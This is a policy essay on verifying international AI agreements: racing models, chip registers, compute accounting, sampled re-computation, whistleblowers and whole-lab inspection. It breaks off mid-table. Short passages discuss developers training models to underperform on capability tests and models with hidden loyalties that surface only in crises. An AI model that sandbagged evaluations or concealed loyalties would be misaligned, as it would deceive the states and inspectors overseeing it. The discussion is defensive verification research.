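Information can affect how recklessly states race, but it can help them respond to cheating only if they have an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this second role with two AI companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to states. Safety knowledge advances at a speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. When AI gets ahead of safety, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They can agree to advance only as fast as safety does, and return to racing if either goes faster.

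Each company can see the other's models only after a delay of *L*. By then a cheater has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the agreed speed as a fraction of the maximum. If the agreed speed is half the maximum and new models stay hidden for six months, that lead equals three months of progress at top speed. Agreements hold whatever the delay if the danger is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger they hold only if *L* is below a certain limit, and at low levels they don't hold at all. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in outside evaluators who work inside companies and report on models before release, as Amodei has proposed.

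Friendship also makes restraint harder here, because friends gain more from advancing quickly together and so need a greater danger before they will slow down. Lasting restraint is possible only if the danger is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and *b* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With *g* = 0.5, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the minimum is 0.5. If *b* falls to 0.5 because the two sides hurt each other less, the minimum rises to 0.75.

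In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) examines how long the leader in a two-country pause would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed development. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The agreement is worth the cost of monitoring as long as this catch-up time is more than about 6.9 months. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, which makes a secret project faster, and the catch-up time drops below the limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months.

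In Gan's illustrative scenario, if the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and if nothing else changed, the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start. An alliance that spreads chips and methods among its members would move them towards this case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a simple model of two blocs to suggest judging agreements in general by how much they raise the first defector's chance of winning. Sharing the means to build AI does badly by that test.

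### More than two states

Most of these models have only two competitors, and none of the sharing bargains includes an outside rival. Adding China would weaken the bargain in two ways. First, an alliance competing with China would not want its followers to stop doing research, since they might discover something the leader missed. Second, the threat to go back to racing forever if a member broke the rules would be hard to believe. If Britain broke them, the United States might keep sharing with it anyway, because a split would help China. Knowing this, Britain would have less to fear from getting caught.

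In an alliance of nine, several members would probably be too far behind for the leader to have a selfish reason to help them. In the worked example, the leader would share with a country two advances behind but not with one three behind. Followers could narrow the gap by pooling their own research, as the bridge-power proposal suggests, but if they came too close to the leader, they might prefer to race. Results for two states also may not carry over to a larger group. In a version of their model with three competitors, Stafford and colleagues find that two leaders and one follower can sometimes be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader.

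The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. Stafford and Trager allow for private companies doing the research, if the state can control who gets access to it. The US government can block such access but cannot easily force companies to grant it. A follower's government might also promise to do no research while one of its companies continued it.

Finally, an alliance would have to decide what counts as one advance. Stafford and Trager leave this open but suggest that the leader could share everything it had learned up to a certain date. Suppose the rule was to share everything more than a year old, and a year's research produced two advances. The gap would be two, and in the example both sides would keep the deal. If AI then doubled the speed of research, the gap would grow to four under the same rule, and the leader would do better to stop sharing.

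## What technical checks can show

When Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared how many it had and where they were, and in the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the declared sites to count them. Inspectors then watched crews destroy the missiles, 2,692 by mid-1991, and could return at short notice to look for any that remained. For thirteen years, American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, to check that no banned missiles left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

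*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, credits new ways of verifying missiles with helping to make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. But missiles are easier to count than AI training runs. The Soviet SS-20 was about 16 metres long, and a single factory assembled it. The treaty banned such missiles on both sides, so one missile in the wrong place would have proved a violation.

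A training run uses chips that members may own in large numbers. A member could use the same chips to answer customers' questions in March and train a forbidden model in April, and the building would look no different. The main product is a file, which staff can copy or delete. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state can learn little about another's computations from outside, and that inspectors should concentrate on the chips because they are physical objects. Inspectors would count chips much as the INF inspectors counted missiles, but they would also have to find out what the chips had been used for.

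### Four claims to check

In an alliance like the one Forethought proposes, members would want evidence for four claims about each other.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has trained a model above 10^27 FLOP without approval | Chip records, logs of computing work, repeated samples of that work, power data, intelligence | Potentially strong for large declared sites, after several years of development; weaker for undeclared sites |
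| Approved runs have kept to their purpose | Training code and data, tests of the finished model | Good on what went into the model, weaker on what it can do |
| Members have handed over all the knowledge they promised | Attempts to reproduce results, research records, interviews | Can expose some omissions but cannot prove that there are none |
| The shared model is the declared one and serves no single member | Digital fingerprints, training records, tests of behaviour | Strong on which model it is, weak on hidden loyalties |

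*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that members use compute as declared, and rule out undeclared uses at both known and hidden data centres. The paper describes six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle be enough on its own: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. It covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it has little to offer on smaller projects.

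### Where the chips are

An alliance would first need to know how many chips a forbidden run takes. Analysts usually count compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, which can do nearly 10^15 operations per second at a precision widely used for training. A well-run training job might get 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip. At that rate, a run at the limit in Forethought's draft treaty would take

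10^27 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days.

About 320,000 chips could finish it in 90 days, and about 79,000 in a year.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The process might go like this:

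1. Chipmakers report every AI chip they sell, with its serial number and buyer.
2. Owners declare where their chips are, including those they bought before the register existed.
3. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave.
4. Owners report each chip they move, sell or scrap, and inspectors check a selection of these reports.

MIRI thinks physical inspections of this kind could start immediately. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. But AI developers often rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so the register would have to record who used each chip as well as who owned it.

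Chips could also report their own locations. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, but if someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

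A register could miss smuggled chips, and Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones. Members would therefore want a second way to find undeclared sites, such as checking for heavy power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A cluster of 320,000 H100s would need about 450 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station, and one of 79,000 would need about 110. Newer chips do more work per watt, but a site on this scale would still need a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment.

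In an August 2026 report, the Washington think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies look for such sites with satellite images and infrared sensors, and compare what they find with chip sales. These methods work best against a single large site and would be much less useful if a member spread the work over several smaller ones. They also cannot show whether a known data centre is training a model or serving customers.

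### What the chips have been doing

Once inspectors know how many chips a member has, they can use "compute accounting" to check how it used them. They multiply the number of chips by the length of the period, then subtract the declared work they have confirmed. If fewer than 29 million chip-days remain unexplained, the member could not have done a run above the limit with those chips during that period. A proper account would also have to cover runs that span more than one period.

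Some chips can already provide evidence of how they are used. With secure boot, a chip starts only software that has an approved signature. Confidential computing, which the H100 chip supports, keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the machine and can produce a signed statement of which program ran there. Baker and colleagues think features like these could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any method. But they find serious security problems, and some existing chips might have to be replaced.

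Followers would have another reason for caution. Most of these chips are American designs, and the United States has more compute to inspect than any other member. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can examine the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so allies would have to trust the American designer. Adding new features would take several years, but the new chips would spread quickly once they were on sale. If the total stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, today's chips will make up only about 15% of it in two years.

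Devices outside the chips avoid part of this problem, because older factories can make them and both sides can examine the designs. Harack and colleagues think that suitable devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, although doing so at scale raises many unanswered questions. One such device is a network tap, which copies data passing through a cable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside is harder, but that traffic shows more clearly what the chips are doing together.

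Power meters can provide a rougher check. Training a model often uses power in a different pattern from serving customers, but MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably tell the two apart if a state tried to mislead them. It is more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to anything else. The slow link could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would only have to check the cables, without seeing any code. This would suit data centres that members use only to run finished models.

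### Repeating a sample of the work

The most direct way to check a declared job is to do part of it again. The member would first commit to its records by publishing a hash of each one, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file even slightly gives a different hash, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. The check would then work as follows:

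1. During the job, the data centre saves its code, its data and regular copies of the model's weights, and sends its allies the hashes.
2. The allies choose some of these records at random.
3. The data centre sends the chosen records to a sealed facility, where a computer confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The computer repeats that part of the job and compares its results with the recorded ones.
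5. The allies learn whether the results agree, but they do not see the records.

The allies need to check relatively few records to find a false one. If 2% of the records are false, checking 150 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.98^150 is about 0.95. If only 0.26% are false, they need to check about 1,150 for the same chance. This assumes that a false record always fails the test when checked, but Baker and colleagues list detecting misleading code and data as an open problem.

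Rounding also makes it harder for inspectors to check a computation by repeating it. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 both times and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds up to 1.01. AI chips do vast numbers of such additions, so two correct runs of the same computation can give slightly different answers, and inspectors who allow for this might also accept a falsified result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly. This result applies to running a model, so inspectors could now demand an exact match for that kind of computation.

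The facility must be sealed because members would send it some of their most valuable secrets. In the Oxford design, the inspecting and inspected states both control what enters and leaves, and each might be able to erase all the data if it feared an attack. A neutral country would host the facility. An alliance could set up several in different countries, so that no host could halt inspections by closing the one on its territory.

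IFP cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small demonstration of a highly secure data centre and $277–345 million for a full-scale one. Both are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. Harack and colleagues think construction could start now. The main obstacle, as with stored model weights, is protecting against the most capable states. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using taps to collect evidence elsewhere and evaluating it on computers disconnected from outside networks.

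Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the facility unnecessary. They could let a data centre prove that it had done a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such proofs have taken vastly more computing than the calculation itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research workshop, describes rapid progress over the past two years and says real-time proofs for running frontier models should become increasingly plausible in coming years. Methods for proving how much compute a training run used are at an earlier stage.

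### What a 2% error could hide

Compute accounting's success depends on its accuracy. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, and at that rate the stock would now be around 36 million. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If American allies have about half of the rest, the alliance would have roughly 30 million H100 equivalents. This is far more than the bridge-power blueprint's October 2025 count, presumably because that count covered only part of the stock.

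If all 30 million chips worked together at the assumed rate, they could do 10^27 FLOP in about 23 hours. A 2% error in the chip count would leave 600,000 chips unaccounted for, about as much compute as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Those missing chips could complete a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP in 48 days, or seven in a year. To rule out even one such run in a year, the error would have to be below about 0.26%.

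Public estimates are far less accurate than this. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Companies' own records would be much more accurate, but even an exact count of chips would not be enough, because inspectors would also have to estimate how efficiently each declared job could have run. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research.

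The example is pessimistic in one respect, because 600,000 H100s in one hidden building would draw about 840 megawatts, so allies would probably notice them. Small errors at hundreds of declared sites would be harder to detect. Training one model on chips so far apart would be difficult today, but Harack and colleagues assume that it will become practical with little loss of efficiency. MIRI says inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. One such site would take 16 years to reach the limit alone, but several might be used together.

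The problem mostly concerns the United States. If a smaller member had 300,000 chips, a 2% error would leave 6,000 uncounted, and those chips would need 13 years to do the run. Inspectors could therefore accept a much less precise account from most followers than from the United States.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit even if members do not pool their methods. Suppose algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10^26 in two years, or 3.2 million chip-days. If the alliance's chip stock also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, that run would use about 0.004% of the alliance's yearly chip-time, compared with 0.26% now. The accounting would have to become sixty times more precise to keep detecting models of the same capability.

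The project could lower the limit, but algorithms could suddenly improve faster than it could adjust. In the kind of intelligence explosion Forethought considers, they might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. The same run would then take 289 chip-days, or about ten chips for a month, and no method of counting chips could detect a run that small. A compute limit is therefore most useful before AI research accelerates sharply, and the alliance would need other evidence afterward.

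### Whether approved runs keep to their purpose

An approved run must not produce a model that can "meaningfully automate" AI research. If a member wanted to train a large model for drug discovery, inspectors could repeat samples of the run to check which code and data it used. They might also confirm that the data excluded certain material. IFP gives the example of companies proving that they have not trained on dangerous virology research, without revealing the rest of their data.

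It is harder to establish what the finished model can do. A model that learned to program for drug discovery could also write code for AI experiments. IFP reports that each recent generation of models has automated more AI research tasks, so almost any general model above the limit would probably automate some of this work. The alliance would have to decide how much automation counted as "meaningful", perhaps by setting a maximum score on a set of research tasks. Baker and colleagues point out that even verifying a score perfectly would not show that it measured the real danger.

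Members could use confidential computing to let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Hashes would confirm that the model the inspectors tested was the one the member later used. However, a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, or improve it afterwards with relatively little further training. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the model's later use and repeat the tests whenever its weights changed. Harack and colleagues expect that testing methods will have to improve enormously before states can rely on them for high-stakes agreements.

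### Whether members have handed everything over

When an ally promises to share knowledge, whether the material is authentic is a separate question from whether it is complete. The recipient can often check authenticity. If the ally supplies a training method, the recipient can test whether it works on a small model. The recipient can also question the researchers who developed the method, check how they produced their results, or compare those results with what other allies know.

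Even then, some doubts may remain. Harack and colleagues describe how the United States considered sharing nuclear control technology with Pakistan to help secure its arsenal. Pakistan worried the equipment might let the United States prevent it from using its own weapons, and neither side could settle the matter.

Completeness is much harder to verify, because the recipient wants proof that nothing was left out. Nuclear inspectors checking whether a state has declared all its material can weigh what enters and leaves a plant and look for a shortfall, but withheld ideas don't leave one. Harack and colleagues think it might be impossible to know whether a state had also done secret research. They rate agreements to transfer knowledge as verifiable today, with political limits, but their example is an agreement to share what states know about AI risks. The rating does not mean that anyone can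 prove the shared knowledge is complete.

Two partial solutions have been proposed. A state could do all research of a certain kind at a few sites, with a known group of people, and connect these sites to a system that shares everything they produce. Or it could supply several independent kinds of evidence, which would be difficult to falsify consistently. For example, an alliance could compare a laboratory's shared methods with its computing logs, its staff's accounts and the experiments it had budgeted for. If 20,000 chips had spent two months on a project that produced no shared results, the allies could ask the laboratory about that project.

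They could also test whether the shared methods explain the laboratory's success. Suppose a member says that it trained its latest model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its allies try the methods on smaller models and calculate that an equally good model should take 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The member might have withheld a method that cuts the required compute by two thirds, or it might have had better data or more skilful engineers, or the allies might have extrapolated badly. The test doesn't help if the member keeps its best model secret.

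Experience with reporting duties outside AI is not encouraging either. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require states to report serious outbreaks, but Harack and colleagues note that states have not done so consistently.

An alliance could make a promise to share knowledge easier to verify by narrowing it. Members might agree to hand over the code, a list of the data and the full logs for every training run above a certain size once the run was a year old. Compute accounting would show whether any large run was missing. Nobody could check a broader promise to share "all relevant knowledge". The narrower promise would leave out insights from small experiments, which may be some of the most valuable.

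### Whether the shared model is the right one

If an ally receives the model's weights, it can easily check that they are the declared ones by comparing their hash with the hash that the project registered at the end of training. If the ally only has access through an interface, it can ask the sealed facility to run the registered model on the same inputs and compare the answers. Exact matches would make it difficult for the provider to substitute a weaker model in the responses that the allies checked.

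A matching hash doesn't show whose interests the model serves. To test whether the model obeys the members' constraints on its loyalties, each member could write its own secret set of situations, such as a trade dispute between Japan and the United States, and check whether the model favours one side. These tests could reveal a consistent bias, but they might miss a loyalty that affects the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances, such as a military crisis.

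With access to the training records, members could look for data or instructions that favoured one country. The records are far too large for people to read in full, so members would need AI to search them. IFP describes "AI inspectors" that would examine secret material, report only whether the inspected member had broken the agreement, and then have their memory wiped. But members would first have to agree that the inspecting AI had no hidden loyalty of its own, and they might have only the same imperfect tests to check it with.

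MIRI also suggests training AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. It thinks this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but could be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Allies can be quite confident that they all have the same model, but much less confident that it would treat them equally in a crisis.

### What people could reveal

Whistleblowers and interviews could provide evidence on all four claims, and an alliance could start using both almost immediately. It might offer staff a confidential channel to an allied inspectorate, legal protection and a home in another member country. Interviewers could question several members of a team separately about the same project and look for inconsistencies.

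The reports disagree about how much to rely on whistleblowers and interviews. MIRI thinks they are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues would mainly use them alongside technical methods. The limited evidence is consistent with all three views, since nobody has yet tested a whistleblower or interview programme against a hidden AI project.

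The chance that someone reports a hidden project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87%. With 20, it is 18%. Real colleagues influence each other, and a government would choose loyal ones, so both figures are probably too high. As AI takes over more research, a hidden project will need fewer people, which would make whistleblowing less reliable at the same time as better algorithms made compute limits harder to enforce.

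### How soon the methods could work

The reports from Oxford, RAND and MIRI are all fairly optimistic about the long term but agree that much of the technology is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could within five years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues see a plausible solution to every problem they identified, though they warn that states could probably get around the technical layers of verification until research progresses. MIRI expects most methods to need years of development, but estimates that one kind of secure processor, which could be added to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test.

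Governments may not have five years to wait. According to IFP, no AI verification technology was mature by August 2026, and barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side. IFP proposes an American consortium of government and industry to pay for prototypes, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre. Governments that wanted a reliable agreement sooner would probably need intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections.

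Some teams have started building the equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that uses network taps and repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is running a test site where an independent team tries to defeat the checks. It promises in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* to publish the results even if its methods fail. Both companies have a commercial interest in the field, and a system that works on one rack may not work across a frontier data centre. Still, their experiments should provide better evidence than the estimates in earlier reports.

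The United States and China may need similar tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and interviews fit under oversight, cryptography and repeated computations under proof, and monitoring devices in data centres under infrastructure. The paper describes the methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing. Allies could develop and test them together first, then offer them to China.

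### What is easier between allies

Allies would have better access to each other's supply-chain records than rivals would. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory in AI chips, and each model of chip needs a fixed amount. The other members could therefore use Korean sales records to check independently how many chips American companies had received. Records from Taiwan's chip factories would make this check much better, but Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group.

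The Five Eyes founders can also build on their existing intelligence sharing. They usually direct it at outsiders, but watching partners is more delicate. In 2013, reports that the US National Security Agency had monitored German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone caused a serious diplomatic dispute. An alliance might avoid some such disputes by agreeing in advance that members may use satellites and electricity records to look for undeclared data centres in each other's territory.

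Allied inspectors could also stay for years, as the Americans did at Votkinsk, and learn what normal work at a site looks like. Inspectors inside laboratories would see far more, but this would make secrets harder to protect. Belfield argues that a joint project would supply some of the evidence as a by-product. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool resources highly verifiable even today, though this does not extend to what members do outside the shared project.

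National law would also help. IFP thinks a government could enforce AI rules on its own companies without new technology, because the companies would fear prosecution. Each ally could criminalize false chip declarations and give inspectors access to company records. These laws would deter a company from cheating without its government's knowledge, but not a government that had ordered the false declaration.

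Small experiments are about as hard to detect among allies as among rivals. A team with 500 chips could do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a month, roughly a two-thousandth of the limit, and still discover a method that greatly reduced the compute needed for a full-scale run. Such experiments are a large part of AI research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research instead of final training runs. To cover every experiment, inspectors would have to monitor universities and small companies too, and they still could not record ideas that researchers kept to themselves.

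## What inspectors would see and what that gives away

Most of the checks described so far require a member to let its allies into its data centres and laboratories. Even a government that was keeping all its promises might refuse, because inspectors looking for a hidden project would also see plenty of other things.

### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Fear of cheating is the usual explanation for why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. Unrestricted inspections could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that such inspections are often too dangerous. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side could use what it learns in a war or a new arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. When it is severe, no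 level of inspection meets both requirements, and the two states go on arming.

A version of their model with invented numbers shows how the requirements can conflict. Two states dispute something worth 10, and a payoff in the next period is worth 90% as much as one now. Without a deal they fight or race, which leaves the inspecting state with 6 and the other with 3, and destroys the remaining 1. The other state could also arm in secret. Each attempt reduces its payoff by 0.1 and has a 15% chance of success, after which it could insist on 8 instead of 3.

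If inspectors catch an attempt with probability *τ*, cheating comes to light with probability 0.15 + 0.85*τ*, because the other side also finds out when an attempt succeeds. The most that the other side can offer for compliance is the 1 that a deal saves. Honesty therefore pays if

0.9 × (0.15 + 0.85*τ*) × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.15 × (8 − 3) − 0.1,

which means that *τ* must be at least 58%.

Suppose that inspections also reveal weaknesses. A perfect inspection would then shift the outcome of any conflict in the inspecting state's favor, and a less thorough one would shift it proportionately less.

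| Shift from a perfect inspection | Detection rate needed to deter cheating | Highest safe detection rate | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.4 | 62% | 90% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 67% | 45% | No |

Above the safe rate, the inspecting state would demand so much in return for keeping the peace that what remained would be too little to keep the other state from refusing inspections and arming. Coe and Vaynman find that when inspections reveal nothing beyond whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat.

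They test the theory on three sets of arms races, which account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In the first, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

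Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They could not agree to limit armies or aircraft, because those limits needed inspectors and Britain would not admit them. One reason was that Britain had guaranteed France's security in the Treaty of Locarno, and ministers feared France would doubt the guarantee if inspections revealed what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard". A member of an AI alliance might likewise keep inspectors out to hide weak cyber defences, or how little its own AI programme had achieved.

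During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons they could monitor without each other's help. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded after satellites became good enough to count missile silos. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. American negotiators also devised a sensor for the missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

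### Why AI is a difficult case

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because it combines two problems. Civilian and military AI look much alike, so inspectors have to look closely to tell what a system is for. AI is also used almost everywhere, so a close look exposes many unrelated secrets. Most technologies that states have managed to limit have only one of these problems. Ships have many uses, but warships are easy to tell from civilian ships. The same plants can produce nuclear fuel and bomb material, but there are few such plants, and inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's other forces.

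Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider an "IAEA for AI", such as the agency in Belfield's design, fundamentally flawed for controlling general AI models. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI without trying to limit AI itself. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on separate chips and networks, and require the systems to give reasons that people can check. The cartel would audit these systems and supply advanced military AI only to states that followed the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

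Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and could insist on certified products. Companies also fear being shut out of regulated markets. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying out could have cost it $600 million a year.

For an alliance, the most useful part of this idea is separating military AI from civilian AI. If military AI ran only on marked chips in separate buildings, inspectors could examine a civilian laboratory without seeing defence secrets. But a member could hide a project in the military buildings unless the cartel's auditors could enter them, and governments guard those buildings most closely.

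Vaynman and Volpe also set conditions for the cartel to work. A member must not be able to keep a secret lead for long or gain a large advantage from it, and the rules must not expose companies' private information in ways that weaken the members. An alliance formed to stop one member from reaching AGI first would almost by definition fail the condition about secret leads. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach AGI at nearly the same time, around the early to mid-2030s. If AI is speeding up AI research as much as Amodei reports, it would be unwise to count on that date or on the powers arriving together.

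### Inspecting a whole laboratory

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary from August, argues that states can verify limits on AI without new technology by putting people inside the companies. The proposal, called whole-lab inspection, is for the United States and China. It would work roughly like this:

1. Inspectors use chipmakers' records to look for large projects outside the known laboratories.
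2. Each AI company gives inspectors read-only access to its messages, work logs, code and records of computing. Companies already keep such records, and most also record what employees type and see on their screens.
3. Inspectors use AI agents, either the company's or trusted outside ones, to search this material for possible violations, and then review whatever the agents find.
4. Inspectors also work in the offices and data centres, where they can question staff and examine equipment.
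5. They start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether any of them are forbidden research.

Inspectors would see about as much as the company's head of information security does, but could not change anything. They could check whether the company follows detailed rules, such as how long AI agents may work without supervision or which skills it may train into a finished model. They could learn little about either from compute records alone.

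One objection to inspections is that Chinese inspectors would learn everything American companies know, and vice versa. AI Frontiers replies that they would learn most of it anyway, because researchers change jobs and publish their work, companies post breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a determined state can bribe staff or hack into the network. This reply overstates how much leaks, since neither country could keep a lead worth racing for if spies could already take everything quickly. Inspectors could also learn much more easily than spies, because they could ask the author of a message what it meant.

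Another weakness is that people behave differently when they know inspectors read their messages. A team with something to hide could work on a separate classified network and leave nothing incriminating in the company's logs. Inspectors would then have to notice that several good researchers had stopped writing to their colleagues, or that the company had more chips than its visible projects needed.

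### Allied inspectors in American laboratories

An alliance would still use whole-lab inspection to look for forbidden training runs, but its members would also want to know whether a laboratory had shared all the methods it promised. Inspectors couldn't settle that from chip records, but they might from messages and work logs. If researchers had spent a month discussing a new training method that never appeared in the shared files, an inspector with full access would probably find out, and could then ask for the missing file or an explanation.

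Access among allies would be much less reciprocal than between the United States and China, which both have frontier laboratories to open. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Britain has no major AI developer, and most other allies have little more to show. The United States would be opening its most valuable companies in exchange for visits to much less advanced ones. It would also want something else, such as money, chipmaking equipment or a promise not to start a rival project. Its inspectors could then check that the promise was being kept.

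American export controls could also obstruct inspections. The June 2026 order against Anthropic would presumably have barred a Japanese inspector from the two models it covered. Unless Congress exempted inspectors in advance, the US government could end much of an inspection programme by letter.

Allies would find inspection easier in other ways. AI Frontiers suggests that if the United States or China refused access, the other could slow its AI development by sabotaging suppliers or corrupting training runs. An inspected state would therefore have to worry that inspectors were choosing targets for sabotage. The Dutch would have much less reason to fear this from the Canadians. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements with each other more easily, because a free press and civilian ownership of the relevant sites leave fewer secrets for inspectors to come across.

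### How sharing makes inspection cheaper

Sharing technology within the alliance should make inspection easier to accept, because an inspector learns little from seeing training methods the alliance already has. In a laboratory that shares nothing, an inspector could take home methods that would save a competitor a year's work.

In the example with invented numbers, a deal was impossible when a perfect inspection shifted 0.8 to the inspecting state. If half of that shift came from training methods and the members then pooled those methods, the shift would fall to 0.4, and any detection rate between 62% and 90% would support a deal.

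Inspection can make sharing easier, because a laboratory is more willing to hand over its methods if it can confirm that the others are doing the same. Members might therefore develop the two together, opening their records on each kind of method to inspectors as they begin to share it.

This argument has an important limit. Letting a British inspector see an American company's training method gives away nothing once Britain has the method, but the company already gave up its advantage by sharing it. A leader that refused to share for fear of losing its lead would have the same reason to refuse inspectors.

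The other is that shared methods help a hidden project succeed. If the chance of success per attempt in the example rose from 15% to 20%, inspectors would have to catch 96% of attempts, but any rate above 28% would be unsafe, so the deal that sharing had made possible would fail again. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

If members shared methods only after a year, an inspector reading this week's messages would see the newest methods while they were still secret. The inspector would have to keep a year of discoveries from their own government, which would be a lot to ask of an official on loan from a national laboratory. If members did not trust inspectors to do this, they could shorten the delay or let inspectors read only messages that were at least a year old. Under the second option, a hidden project could do a great deal before inspectors were allowed to read that year's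 messages.

### What would stay secret

Even allies that shared every training method would have other secrets in the same buildings and computer systems.

| Secret | How an inspector might find it | Possible protection | Problem with the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
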